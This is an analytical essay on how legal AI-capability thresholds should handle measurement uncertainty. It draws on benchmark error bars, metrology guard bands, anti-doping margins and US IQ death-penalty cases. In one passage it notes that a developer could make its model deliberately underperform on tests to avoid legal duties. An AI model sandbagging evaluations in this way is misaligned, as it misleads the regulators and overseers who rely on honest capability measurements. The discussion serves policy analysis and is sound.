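Testing both models on the same questions reduces this error. If a set of questions happens to be hard, both scores fall and the gap changes less. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the formula, where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions:

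Standard error of the gap = √(s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B)

| Threshold | Standard error | Models that straddle it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed 0.99 | 0.13 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, tested on different questions | 0.18 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, same questions, r = 0.5 | 0.13 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, same questions, r = 0.75 | 0.09 | 2 |

The correlations in the table are assumptions, but questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others too. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this kind of paired comparison in general because it makes a test more powerful at no extra cost. For a regulator, though, someone has to retest the reference model whenever the questions change, which may become impossible because companies withdraw old models.

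Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. Its *Methodology* fixes the scores of two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores therefore have no error bars, and every other model's 90% interval describes its position relative to them. That would suit a law whose threshold was "as capable as GPT-5". GPT-5 is still measured with error, but that error is included in the other models' intervals.

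### Newer models and newer tests

The four EU tests are now too easy to separate the best models. Fourati reproduces a table in which Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on GPQA-diamond by late 2025. According to the EU report, HumanEval might have stopped distinguishing leading models by May 2025, and by July a model like OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would make a more realistic threshold than GPT-4o.

The random error shrinks as scores approach 100%. A model with 95% on GPQA-diamond has a standard error of 1.5 points instead of 3.5. A threshold is no easier to apply, however, because the gaps between models also shrink and faulty answer keys account for more of the remaining mistakes. The highest possible EU score is 4.90, so a threshold that followed the leading models would eventually have no room left to rise.

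The current Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis includes none of the four tests. It combines nine newer ones, and its published weights and task counts allow a similar estimate. For eight of the nine tests together, the standard error is at most about 0.9 points if the index is meant to measure performance on these particular tasks, and about 1.5 if it is meant to measure ability in the wider field. Both figures assume that tasks and tests are independent. The ninth test, which has a weight of 15%, ranks pieces of office work against each other, so its error can't be calculated from the number of tasks.

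The band could therefore extend three points on each side, even without the ninth test. With a threshold of 60, that would leave Gemini 4 Carbon (60), Claude Opus 5.5 (59) and GPT-6.2 Astra (about 62) in doubt.

### Twelve disputed points

Question counts don't help much in estimating the uncertainty of the AGI score, where a grader may decide each sub-score only once. Suppose a model has 57 points and twelve one-point awards are in dispute, each equally likely to be given or withheld. The 57 includes six of them. Twelve isn't extreme, since writing, voice, image generation and hallucination alone carry 13 points.

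If graders decide each award independently, the variance is 12 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 3, and the standard deviation is 1.7 points. The total will be between 54 and 60 about 96% of the time. If a single grader decides all twelve and is consistently strict, the model loses six points and gets 51. A consistently lenient grader gives it 63.

Between these extremes, three graders might each decide four awards. The last column of the table gives the chance that the model reaches a threshold of 60, if each grader is equally likely to be strict on all their awards or lenient on all of them.

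| Who decides the twelve awards | Standard deviation | Possible totals | Chance of 60 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judgments | 1.7 | 51 to 63 | 7% |
| Three graders, four awards each | 3.5 | 51, 55, 59 or 63 | 12.5% |
| One grader | 6.0 | 51 or 63 | 50% |

Every row has an expected score of 57 and the same twelve disputed points. Real graders are rarely so consistent, so the true spread probably lies between the first row and the last. Large items also widen the spread. If four of the twelve points belong to a single item that a grader awards or withholds as a whole, as with hallucination, the standard deviation for independent judgments rises from 1.7 to 2.4.

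The regulator also has to add the ordinary random error from questions and runs. Suppose its standard error is 2 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so with independent graders the total has a standard error of √(2² + 1.7²), or 2.6 points. The band then runs from about 52 to 62.

With a single grader of unknown strictness, adding the grader's possible shift to the random error at each end is safer. The grader could have moved the score by 6 points in either direction and random error by another 4, so the range is 47 to 67. If a better set-up could also add 5 points, as it might for a model that the tester hasn't fully elicited, the top rises to 72. A regulator could narrow this range more by having a second grader mark some of the same work than by running the test again.

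### What a statute can settle in advance

Some of the largest differences between published scores aren't errors. Fourati, for example, used the same GPT-5 ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier combined into a total of 58%, but he got a much lower figure because he averaged them differently. He raised each score to a power p, took the average, and raised the result to the power 1/p. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p give more weight to a model's weakest abilities.

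| Way of averaging | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure, averaging over p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

The fall from 58% to 24% is far larger than any plausible measurement error, but it doesn't make GPT-5's ability more uncertain, because the two figures measure different things. A legislature can choose between them, and it would also have to specify details such as what value replaces a zero score. If Fourati had replaced GPT-5's zero for memory storage with 1% instead of one in a million, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been 39% rather than 16%.

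The choice of formula also determines which measurement errors matter. In an equally weighted average, a one-point error in any ability score has the same effect on the total. The law could instead use a model's lowest ability score as the total. Sokolov and colleagues point out that in composites of this kind, only the error in the lowest score counts, except when two abilities are nearly tied for last place. Errors in the other nine scores could then no longer help to cancel it.

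The total also depends on how the abilities are weighted. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) argues that equal weights are wrong because some abilities are more central to human intelligence than others. Its illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and retrieval, and 6% for speed. With the same ability scores, these weights raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%.

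That result is a little odd, because Reynolds objects to equal weights partly on the ground that a system that can't retain anything new is missing something essential. Yet the illustrative set lowers the weight of memory storage from 10% to 7%, so GPT-5's zero there reduces its total less. Reynolds describes the weights as a starting point and recommends reporting both totals, which is sensible for research. A law with a threshold of 60 would have to specify which weights to use, because GPT-5 scores below 60 with equal weights and above it with the illustrative ones.

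A statute that fixes the weights settles the seven-point disagreement but leaves the measurement error, which is almost the same with either set of weights. If each ability score has an independent standard error of 5 points, the total has a standard error of 1.58 points with equal weights and 1.65 with Reynolds's.

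## How do other areas of law treat a measurement that straddles a limit?

Rules in other areas of law often specify in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt. Traffic and anti-doping rules tend to require a margin before anyone is accused, while a safety rule can require one before a product passes. US death-penalty cases are probably the closest parallel to a composite AI score. When a defendant's IQ score is just above the limit, the court has to hear other evidence. The Supreme Court has never decided how courts should combine several scores from one person, and in May 2026 it dismissed a case that raised the question.

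### How a guard band works

In metrology, the science of measurement, a decision rule is a rule for taking uncertainty into account in a pass-or-fail verdict. The main international guide, JCGM 106, is available from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, explains the options more briefly in *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019).

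Suppose a permit lets a factory release wastewater with up to 50 micrograms of mercury per liter, and the test has a standard error of 2 micrograms per liter. Under simple acceptance, the factory passes if the reading is 50 or less. The inspector can instead use a guard band, which is a margin between the legal limit and the reading used as the cutoff. A common width is two standard errors, or 4 micrograms per liter here. Under guarded acceptance, the factory passes only if the reading is 46 or less. Under guarded rejection, it fails only if the reading is above 54.

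```
Reading:              44    46    48    50    52    54    56
                      |-----|-----|-----|-----|-----|-----|
Guarded acceptance:   pass  |  fail
Simple acceptance:    pass              |  fail
Guarded rejection:    pass                          |  fail
```

Now take a clean factory whose true level is 47 and a dirty one whose true level is 53.

| Rule | Clean factory fails | Dirty factory passes |
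|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance | 69% | 0.02% |
| Simple acceptance | 7% | 7% |
| Guarded rejection | 0.02% | 69% |

The guard band almost eliminates one error but makes the other about ten times as likely. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), another edition of the guide, calls the risk of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and that of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. For a capability threshold, these are the risks of a missed trigger and a false trigger, respectively. Only better measurement reduces both risks. If the standard error fell from 2 to 1, simple acceptance would misjudge each factory about 0.1% of the time.

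ILAC also calls simple acceptance "shared risk", because an item with a reading exactly on the limit may have a 50% chance of being over it. Under ILAC's four-verdict option, with the same guard band, a reading of 48 would be a conditional pass and 52 a conditional fail. This reflects the uncertainty better, but a law would still have to say what happens to a factory that conditionally fails.

Laboratories are expected to agree on the decision rule with the customer before measuring, because the same reading can pass with one guard band and fail with another. An inspector who could choose the band after seeing the reading could in effect choose the verdict.

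The direction of the guard band also affects whether the factory benefits from a more precise test. It does under guarded acceptance, since a standard error of 1 would let it pass at 48 instead of 46. Under guarded rejection, a less precise test helps the factory because a larger standard error gives it a wider margin.

Regulators can avoid this by fixing the margin for every laboratory or by limiting how imprecise a test may be. One rule that ILAC cites limits the error of the standard weights used to check a weighing machine to a third of the error allowed in the machine. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the British accreditation body UKAS, gives a worked example of "constrained" simple acceptance, in which the laboratory may compare the reading directly with the limit only if the measurement uncertainty is small enough.

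None of these rules corrects a biased test. JCGM 106 assumes the tester has already corrected for all known, significant systematic effects. If the mercury test always read 5 micrograms too low, the dirty factory's readings would cluster around 48, and even guarded acceptance would pass it 16% of the time instead of 0.02%.

### Margins for drivers and athletes

Speeding is a standard example of guarded rejection. ILAC says that police should be highly confident that a driver broke the limit before they issue a ticket, since the case may end up in court. If a radar gun has a standard error of 2 km/h and police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h, they need a margin of 3.1 standard errors, so they would issue tickets only for readings above about 106 km/h.

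Britain's drink-driving law builds in a margin without fixing its size. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a suspect gives two breath specimens, and the court uses only the lower reading. The limit in England and Wales has long been 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 milliliters of breath, so a driver who blows 37 and then 34 is within it.

If the errors in the two readings are independent, a driver exactly at the limit has a 25% chance of being found over it, compared with 50% for a single reading. The second reading doesn't help a driver whose machine reads too high both times.

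The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) uses an explicit margin for substances that have a permitted threshold. ILAC gives the formula from WADA's 2014 rules:

Decision limit = threshold + 1.645 × the largest standard uncertainty WADA accepts

For a threshold of 1,000 units and a maximum standard uncertainty of 100, the decision limit would be about 1,165. An athlete whose true level was exactly 1,000 would test above that limit no more than 5% of the time. WADA usually bases the maximum uncertainty on results from rounds of testing involving many laboratories. The margin is the same for every laboratory, however precise it is, so the choice of laboratory doesn't help or hurt an athlete.

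### Hall v. Florida: an IQ score of 71

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishments forbids executing people with intellectual disability, but it left the states to work out how to identify them. Clinicians use three criteria: intellectual functioning significantly below average, deficits in adaptive functioning (learning basic skills and adjusting to changing circumstances), and onset during childhood or adolescence.

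IQ tests address the first criterion. An IQ score, like the AGI score, combines results from several kinds of mental task, and examiners use judgment in marking some answers. The average score is 100, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary across the population, is about 15. Florida required a score at least two standard deviations below average, meaning about 70 or lower.

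Freddie Lee Hall was on death row in Florida for a 1978 murder. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), he had nine IQ evaluations in 40 years, with scores from 60 to 80. The sentencing court excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, which left scores from 71 to 80. Florida's courts treated any score above 70 as conclusive, so Hall couldn't rely on other evidence, such as school records in which teachers repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled.

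The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Hall. In the majority opinion, Justice Anthony Kennedy faulted Florida's rule for treating the score as final when experts would consider other evidence, and for ignoring the test's imprecision. A score can vary with the person's health, practice on earlier tests, the examiner's manner, subjective marking and lucky guesses.

Test publishers report an average standard error of measurement of 2.16 points for one leading adult test and 2.30 for another. The Court treated a score of 71 as a range of 66 to 76 with 95% confidence.

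The Court held that when a score falls within the test's margin of error, the defendant must be able to present other evidence of disability, including adaptive deficits. It neither found Hall disabled nor abolished the cutoff of 70. Hall didn't challenge states that drew a strict line at 75 or higher, which amounts to a limit of 70 with a five-point guard band. But the Court's remedy differs from an ordinary guard band because a score of 71 to 75 leads to further inquiry instead of an automatic result.

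### The dissent in Hall

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the four dissenters, argued that Florida already allowed for error because defendants could submit as many IQ scores as they liked, and several consistent scores above 70 give much more confidence than one. He also objected to the majority's five-point margin because the standard error on Hall's latest test was only 2.16 points.

Alito's most interesting objection was that a margin for measurement error would transform the burden of proof, because a defendant could meet the IQ requirement even when his true IQ was probably above 70. States may require a defendant to show that disability is more likely than not. Alito calculated that a defendant who scores 72 on a test with a standard error of 2 has about a 17% chance of a true IQ of 70 or below. If the law uses a margin of two standard errors, a score of 74 would also qualify, though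 the chance is then only about 2.5%.

The 17% figure doesn't account for how common different IQs are. More people have a true IQ of 74 than of 70, so for someone chosen at random from the general population, the chance is closer to 10%. But low IQs are probably more common among defendants who claim intellectual disability. The same score can therefore justify different probabilities, depending on which group the court compares the defendant with.

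Alito's calculation is a good argument against treating an error range that includes 70 as proof of disability, but a weaker one against hearing more evidence, which is what the majority required. He replied that evidence about someone's daily life can't show low intelligence, because adaptive functioning is a separate criterion, and that measuring it depends largely on subjective judgment. The majority relied on the psychiatric profession's diagnostic manual, which states that a person with an IQ above 70 may function like someone with a lower score.

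Hall's results suggest that the standard error leaves out some things that can change a score. *Intellectual Disability, IQ Measurement Error, and the Death Penalty* reports that three examiners gave him scores of 73, 80 and 71. If each test had a standard error of 2.16 and nothing else differed, three scores would span nine points or more only about 1% of the time. His health, the test edition or the examiner may have affected his scores, just as a change of scaffold can move a model's score outside its error bars.

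The Court returned to the issue in *Moore v. Texas* (2017), which involved a score of 74 and a range of 69 to 79. A Texas court had discounted the lower part of the range because the defendant had probably made a poor effort and been depressed during the test. The Supreme Court held that such facts about an individual can't narrow the range. Texas therefore had to consider his adaptive functioning too.

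### Hamm v. Smith: five scores from one man

*Hall* left open what a court should do when a defendant has several IQ scores. That question reached the U.S. Supreme Court in the case of Joseph Clifton Smith, whom Alabama had sentenced to death for a 1997 murder. According to *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), his scores over the years were 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Alabama requires a defendant to prove an IQ of 70 or below, along with adaptive deficits that began before age 18.

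All of Smith's scores were above 70, but the lowest, 72, had an error range of 69 to 75. The federal trial court called it a close case, considered evidence about his schooling and daily life, and concluded that he was intellectually disabled. The appeals court agreed. In 2024, the Supreme Court asked the appeals court whether it had relied only on the bottom of that range or had weighed all the evidence. The appeals court replied that it had taken a "holistic" approach and weighed all the evidence.

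The width of the range depends on which error bars a court uses. The 69 is one standard error below 72, while the published ranges for Smith's last two tests were 95% intervals. A 95% interval around the 72 would have run from 66 to 78.

Alabama told the Supreme Court that judges could combine the scores in any of several ways. The table applies Alabama's suggested methods to Smith's scores and includes the rejected lowest-score method for comparison.

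| Method | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
| Bottom of the lowest score's range | 69 |
| Composite score, assuming a correlation of 0.9 between tests | 73.5 |
| Median score | 74 |
| Average score | 74.6 |
| Overlap of the 95% ranges for the last three tests | 72 to 78 |
| Highest score only | 78 |

The composite is lower than the average because scoring that low on five tests is rarer than scoring that low on one. Smith's scores fall short of 100 by a total of 127 points. If the correlation between every pair of tests is 0.9, the composite is 100 − 127 / √(5 + 20 × 0.9), or 73.5. That correlation is an assumption, because none of the experts in the case calculated a composite.

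On 21 May 2026, the Court dismissed the case as "improvidently granted", meaning the justices decided they shouldn't have agreed to hear it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains that the Court may do this when a case presents a legal question too abstractly. News From The States' *U.S. Supreme Court upholds ruling sparing Alabama death row inmate from execution* (2026) reports that the vote was 5–4. The ruling sparing Smith stands, but the Supreme Court set no rule for combining scores.

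The dismissal is one sentence long, and only two of the five justices in the majority, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, explained their votes. Sotomayor wrote that everyone in the case agreed that the Constitution requires no single formula, and that Alabama hadn't asked the trial court to use one. The lower courts weren't divided on the question either. All three experts had considered the scores together with other evidence and used clinical judgment, an approach she regarded as consistent with professional practice.

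Alito wrote the main dissent and again wanted clearer rules. He described three reasonable methods: a composite score, the median if the 95% ranges all overlap, or an expert's judgment about where the scores cluster. A court that used any of them and found an IQ above 70 could reject the claim on that ground alone. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in a separate dissent that the Court should overrule *Atkins*.

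### Is it better to combine scores or weigh all the evidence?

Alito was right that relying on the lowest score is dangerous. If a man with a true IQ of 78 takes one test with a standard error of 2.5 points, the 95% range around his score has a 12% chance of reaching down to 70. If he takes five such tests, the chance that at least one range reaches 70 is 46%, so relying on the lowest score becomes less accurate with more testing.

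Counting only the highest score makes the opposite error, because it can place a person above the limit when their true IQ is below it. A man with a true IQ of 68 has a 21% chance of scoring above 70 on one test, but a 70% chance of doing so at least once in five. Alito thought that higher scores deserve more weight, because anxiety, illness or lack of effort can lower a score while nothing should raise it above a person's ability. Sotomayor cited an expert who rejects this view, and the errors listed in *Hall* include practice and lucky guesses, which can raise a score.

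A composite score avoids both problems, but the court still has to decide whether it measures performance on these five tests or general intelligence. Alito would let a court reject a claim if the composite's error range stayed above 70. With the assumed correlation of 0.9 and a standard error of 2.5 on each test, the 95% range for Smith's performance on these five tests is about 71 to 76, so the court could reject his claim. If the five tests are only a sample of ways to measure general intelligence, the range is about 69 to 78, and the case would stay open. An AI model's result can similarly depend on whether the law is concerned with 200 particular questions or the field they represent.

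The drawback of the holistic approach is that its outcomes are hard to predict. The trial court said the outcome largely depended on which expert it believed. Alabama's expert thought the uneven pattern of Smith's subtest scores pointed to a learning disability, while Smith's experts thought his scores were consistent with intellectual disability. Hendrycks and colleagues' warning about totals applies here too, since people with very different abilities can get the same total.

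A month later, the Court declined to hear a similar claim from Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner. Totenberg (2026), in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case*, reported that he would probably be executed, although experts for both the defense and the state had found him ineligible. A refusal to hear a case isn't a ruling on its merits, but this one shows that agreement between experts doesn't guarantee the result they recommend.

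Sotomayor's argument for waiting is reasonable, because Smith's case was a poor one for choosing a formula that no expert had applied to him. But case-by-case judgment seems hard to scale as a way of applying a legal threshold. It may work for a few death-penalty cases a year. Smith's lawyers identified only 43 rulings since *Hall* in which courts had evaluated multiple IQ scores.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

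IQ tests have a much firmer basis than AI composites. An IQ score of 70 is about two standard deviations below the population average, but a score of 80 on the AGI scale has no such reference point.

IQ examiners are also trained, and test publishers report standard errors by age group. One source Kennedy cited for the practice of reporting an IQ test's error dates from 1944. The error in an AGI score is harder to state because it depends so much on who marks the answers. If courts can't treat an IQ score as exact, they have even less reason to treat an AI composite score as exact.

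In his *Hall* dissent, Alito noted that the main professional association for intellectual disability raised its IQ cutoff from 70 to between 70 and 75 in 1992, then returned to about 70 in 2002. He thought constitutional law shouldn't depend on such changes. AI testers revise their methods far more often, so a law tied to those methods would be even less stable.

AI tests have a big advantage over IQ tests because they are much easier to repeat. Smith took five IQ tests in about 35 years, and people can improve with practice. A tester can start each run with a fresh copy of a model that has no memory of earlier runs, so repeating a fixed test can make the run-to-run error that concerned the Court in *Hall* very small.

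Kennedy also wrote that several similar scores may all be wrong if a test is flawed or an examiner gives it badly every time. A model that runs out of tokens on every attempt can get the same low score a hundred times. A narrow error range would then be a poor reason to exclude other evidence, such as what users have managed to do with the model.

A defendant facing execution has a strong reason to underperform deliberately, and a developer that wants to avoid legal duties has a strong reason to make its model do the same. *Moore* prevents a court from using poor effort to narrow a defendant's error range, but it would not stop an AI regulator from taking weak elicitation into account. Alito's reason for trusting higher scores applies only partly to models, because leaked answers can inflate a score.

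These areas of law differ from an AI capability threshold most in the consequences of a mistake. A wrongful execution is irreversible, and a false doping or drink-driving finding can end a career or take away a license, which is a good reason to give the accused the benefit of the doubt. A false trigger might subject an AI developer to an unnecessary audit or a delayed release, while a missed one might leave the public exposed to a dangerous model. A regulator could therefore reasonably put the guard band on the opposite side of the threshold, as one might for mercury in waste water. But if the law also punished a developer for failing to report that its model had crossed the threshold, the developer's position would be more like the accused driver's.

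## What should the trigger do when the band contains the threshold?

If a test leaves it unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold, the law should probably impose its lighter, reversible duties at once, require a fixed amount of further testing, and set a date for a final decision. Whether the heavier duties should apply in the meantime depends on how much worse a missed trigger would be than a false one. That is a political judgment, though some arithmetic shows what each answer implies.

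### Three possible rules

Suppose the threshold is 60, the standard error is 2 points, and there is no systematic error for now. A regulator could act on the measured score, so that duties begin at a reading of 60. It could instead act unless the score is clearly below the threshold, or act only if the score is clearly above it. These three options correspond to the acceptance rules that metrologists use for factories and laboratories.

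If "clearly" means with one-sided 95% confidence, the margin is 1.645 standard errors, or 3.3 points. Duties then begin at 56.7 under the precautionary rule and at 63.3 under the lenient one. The table shows the chance of a wrong legal result.

| True score | Act on the measured score (60) | Act unless clearly below (56.7) | Act only if clearly above (63.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 (false trigger) | 2% | 36% | 0.01% |
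| 58 (false trigger) | 16% | 74% | 0.4% |
| 60 (missed trigger) | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 62 (missed trigger) | 16% | 0.4% | 74% |
| 64 (missed trigger) | 2% | 0.01% | 36% |

The lenient rule misses a model at 62 about three times in four. The precautionary rule wrongly catches a model at 58 just as often, so choosing between them means deciding which error to accept.

In the trial of the proposed EU score, which used GPT-4o's 0.99 as the threshold, the choice of rule would have changed the status of four of the 33 models. With a standard error of 0.13, the precautionary rule would have also covered Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini, while the lenient rule would have exempted Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o itself.

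For a single test, the precautionary rule gives the same results as a threshold of 56.7, but setting the threshold and the margin separately lets the rule adjust when testing improves. If the standard error falls to 1 point, the margin falls to 1.6 points and duties begin at 58.4, whereas a threshold of 56.7 would stay the same until legislators amended the law. Keeping the two numbers separate also lets the public see how much of the rule reflects concern about capability and how much reflects doubt about the test.

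### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that the model's true score is at or above the threshold, F the cost of a false trigger and M the cost of a missed one. If the regulator acts, it makes a mistake only when the true score is below the threshold. If it doesn't act, it makes a mistake only when the true score is at or above it. So:

Expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × F

Expected cost of not acting = p × M

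Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

Act when p > F / (F + M)

If a false trigger and a missed trigger are equally harmful, the regulator should act when the probability p that the system is above the threshold exceeds 50%. If a missed trigger is nine times as harmful as a false one, the regulator should act when p exceeds 10%.

Suppose that a model scores 58. The score alone doesn't determine p, which also depends on the regulator's prior, meaning what it believed before the test. The simplest prior treats every true score in the region as equally likely, which makes p 16%. The regulator should then act if a missed trigger would do more than 5.3 times as much harm as a false one.

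A regulator may also have tested the developer's previous model or know how much computation went into training. Suppose this led it to expect a score of about 54, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The test is more precise than that expectation, so the reading gets four-fifths of the weight. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 54, or 57.2, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

| Belief before the test | Chance that the true score is 60 or more | Act if a missed trigger costs more than |
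|---|---|---|
| All scores in the region equally likely | 16% | 5.3 times a false one |
| About 54, give or take 4 | 6% | 16 times a false one |
| About 62, give or take 4 | 25% | 3 times a false one |

The last two rows are statistically better than the first but would be awkward as law, because two models could both score 58 and be treated differently based on their developers' track records. A statute could avoid this by specifying the first prior for everyone, though this would be somewhat less accurate.

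With that prior, each 95% margin implies a judgment about how much worse one error is than the other. Duties begin under the precautionary rule when p reaches 5%, which makes sense if a missed trigger is 19 times as bad as a false one. The lenient rule makes sense if a false trigger is 19 times as bad as a missed one. A legislature that chose 95% only because scientists often use it would have adopted one of those ratios without debating it. If it thought a missed trigger was four times as bad as a false one, duties should begin at a reading of about 58.3.

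Nobody has a good estimate of M, which may include a small chance of a catastrophe. The formula also treats the harm as appearing suddenly at 60, even though a model at 60.1 is about as dangerous as one at 59.9. If danger rises gradually with capability, mistakes about models this close to the threshold matter little either way. The serious mistakes involve models whose true scores are far above the threshold, and these mistakes mostly come from systematic error.

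Systematic error also changes p a lot. If a better set-up would have added 2 points to the 58, the best estimate becomes 60 and p rises from 16% to 50%. The regulator should then act even if the two mistakes are equally bad. Someone deciding a real case would probably learn more from asking how hard the testers tried than from refining the estimate of how much worse one mistake is than the other.

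### The case for precaution

Much of the argument for acting early is that unnecessary action is easier to reverse than harm. A regulator can lift an unneeded audit requirement next month, but it can't undo the theft of a dangerous model or an attack carried out with its help. The usual bias in testing also supports acting early. Weak elicitation lowers scores, so a score just below the threshold is more suspect than one just above it, unless leaked answers have inflated the results.

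Precaution also gives a developer time to practice. In 2025, Anthropic gave this as one reason for releasing its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it was sure the model needed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary, ties safeguards to capability thresholds. The relevant threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not a composite score, and a model that reached it needed protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

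Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model also needed the higher protections if the company hadn't yet determined that it was sufficiently far below the threshold. This is the rule of acting unless the score is clearly below, but without a numerical margin. Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 protections for every earlier model but couldn't for Claude Opus 4. It had not found that the model was over the threshold either, and it called the protections precautionary and provisional. It could remove or adjust them if further study showed that the model was below.

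The rule still distinguished between models, since Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which it released at about the same time. According to Anthropic's longer report on the safeguards, the company started work on them when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't require them, because it anticipated that future models might.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a precautionary rule for an AI system's failure rate. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable rate. A tester would then calculate an upper bound on the system's true rate and certify the system only if that bound was within the limit, so uncertainty would count against the system. If the same rule were applied to capability scores, a model would be exempt only if the top of its uncertainty band was below the threshold.

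Levy and Perl insist that the authority set the limit publicly and before any testing. They compare it to a speed limit, which reflects a level of accidents that society has implicitly accepted. The margin on a capability threshold should also be set publicly and before testing, as should a laboratory's guard band.

### The case against it

The precautionary rule would impose duties on many models that the legislature meant to exempt. A model with a true score of 58 would face them three times in four, and one at 56 more than a third of the time. If the legislature chose 60 after a long debate, a developer could fairly complain that officials had lowered the threshold to 56.7.

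How much a false trigger matters depends on the duty it imposes. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards used more than 100 security controls and software that monitored the model's inputs and outputs for a narrow class of weapons-related content. The company said the monitoring added moderately to computing costs and could occasionally block legitimate questions. The product was still on sale, however. Under a law that required approval before release, a false trigger could keep a useful model off the market for months.

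A precautionary trigger still draws an arbitrary line. Two nearly identical models with readings of 56.6 and 56.8 get different treatment, just as models at 59.9 and 60.1 do under the simple rule. A margin that depends on each test's standard error is also unfair to companies with less money. Suppose two companies' models both score 57. One company can afford only one run, so its standard error is 2 and it faces the duties. The richer company averages four runs, which lowers its standard error to 1 and raises its cutoff to 58.4, so it doesn't face them. The law could prevent this by fixing one margin for everyone, as anti-doping rules do, or by having the regulator pay for the extra runs.

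The objections are strongest for duties that stop a release and weakest for duties such as better security, record-keeping or an audit. This suggests setting different cutoffs for different duties. A reading of 56.7 might be enough to require secure storage of the model, while the regulator could block its release only at 63.3 or above. Each extra cutoff adds another point where chance can decide the outcome, but fewer duties would depend on each one.

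### What happens when a developer can test again

Retesting after an unclear result helps only if the law controls how many tests count. If a developer may run five tests and submit the lowest score, a model with a true score of 62 will get at least one reading under 60 about 58% of the time. With ten tests, the chance is 82%.

Requiring the developer to average all its results isn't enough if it can choose when to stop testing. It could check the average after each test and stop as soon as the average fell below 60.

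| How a model with a true score of 62 is tested | Chance that its official score is below 60 |
|---|---|
| One test | 16% |
| Lowest of five | 58% |
| Running average, stopping once it is below 60, up to five tests | 20% |
| Average of exactly five | 1.3% |

The last two rows can involve the same tests and the same arithmetic. The developer gains only from being able to stop testing after a favorable result. A regulator eager to impose duties could do the reverse and take the highest of five scores, which would trigger the duties for a model at 58 about 58% of the time.

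The simplest protection is to fix the number of official tests in advance and count all of them. The developer can still test privately as often as it likes. If the official tests use fresh questions and fresh runs, luck in the private tests won't carry over to them.

Levy and Perl's framework likewise lets everyone calculate the sample size beforehand. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from the true value without assuming a bell curve. For a single test with independent questions, guaranteeing a one-sided margin of 3.3 points with 95% confidence takes about 1,400 questions. The calculation can also show that a standard is too strict to test in practice. Levy and Perl give the example of a car braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion. At 99% confidence, the inequality requires roughly two billion billion samples, even if none of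 them fails.

They also say that a retest against the same limit either confirms or defeats the original certificate. Near a threshold, that gives the second test too much weight. Under the precautionary rule, a model with a true score of 56 escapes duties 64% of the time, so two independent tests will disagree 46% of the time. A regulator should combine the results of both tests, unless the first test was flawed or the developer has materially changed the model. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after any such change.

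A fixed number of tests wastes money on models that are obviously far from the threshold. A sequential design lets the regulator stop early but sets a stricter standard each time it checks the results. Medical researchers use such designs in drug trials. In the simplest version, the regulator plans up to five tests and divides its 5% error allowance equally among them, giving each test 1%.

| Tests so far | Clear the model if the average is below | Impose duties if the average is above |
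|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.3 | 64.7 |
| 2 | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| 3 | 57.3 | 62.7 |
| 4 | 57.7 | 62.3 |
| 5 | 57.9 | 62.1 |

A model at exactly 60 has a 1% chance of meeting the standard for clearance at each of the five looks, so its total chance of clearance is at most 5%. A model at 54 has a 75% chance of clearance after a single test. More elaborate versions of this procedure leave less of the error allowance unused.

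The result for a model close to 60 may still be unclear after the fifth test. Testing until it becomes clear isn't practical, because the number of tests needed grows with the square of the precision required. The regulator needs about 25 tests for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that a model at 59 is below 60. It needs about 99 tests for a model at 59.5 and nearly 2,500 for one at 59.9.

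### Provisional duties and a final date

Sokolov and colleagues propose three possible verdicts for their compliance score. A system passes if its whole interval is above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below, and is undecided otherwise. In their worked example, the score is 0.808 and the interval runs from 0.768 to 0.847. The system passes at a threshold of 0.75, but at 0.80 it is undecided and goes to further review. The score comes with a signed certificate that records the method, the interval, and a deadline for measuring again, ninety days after issue.

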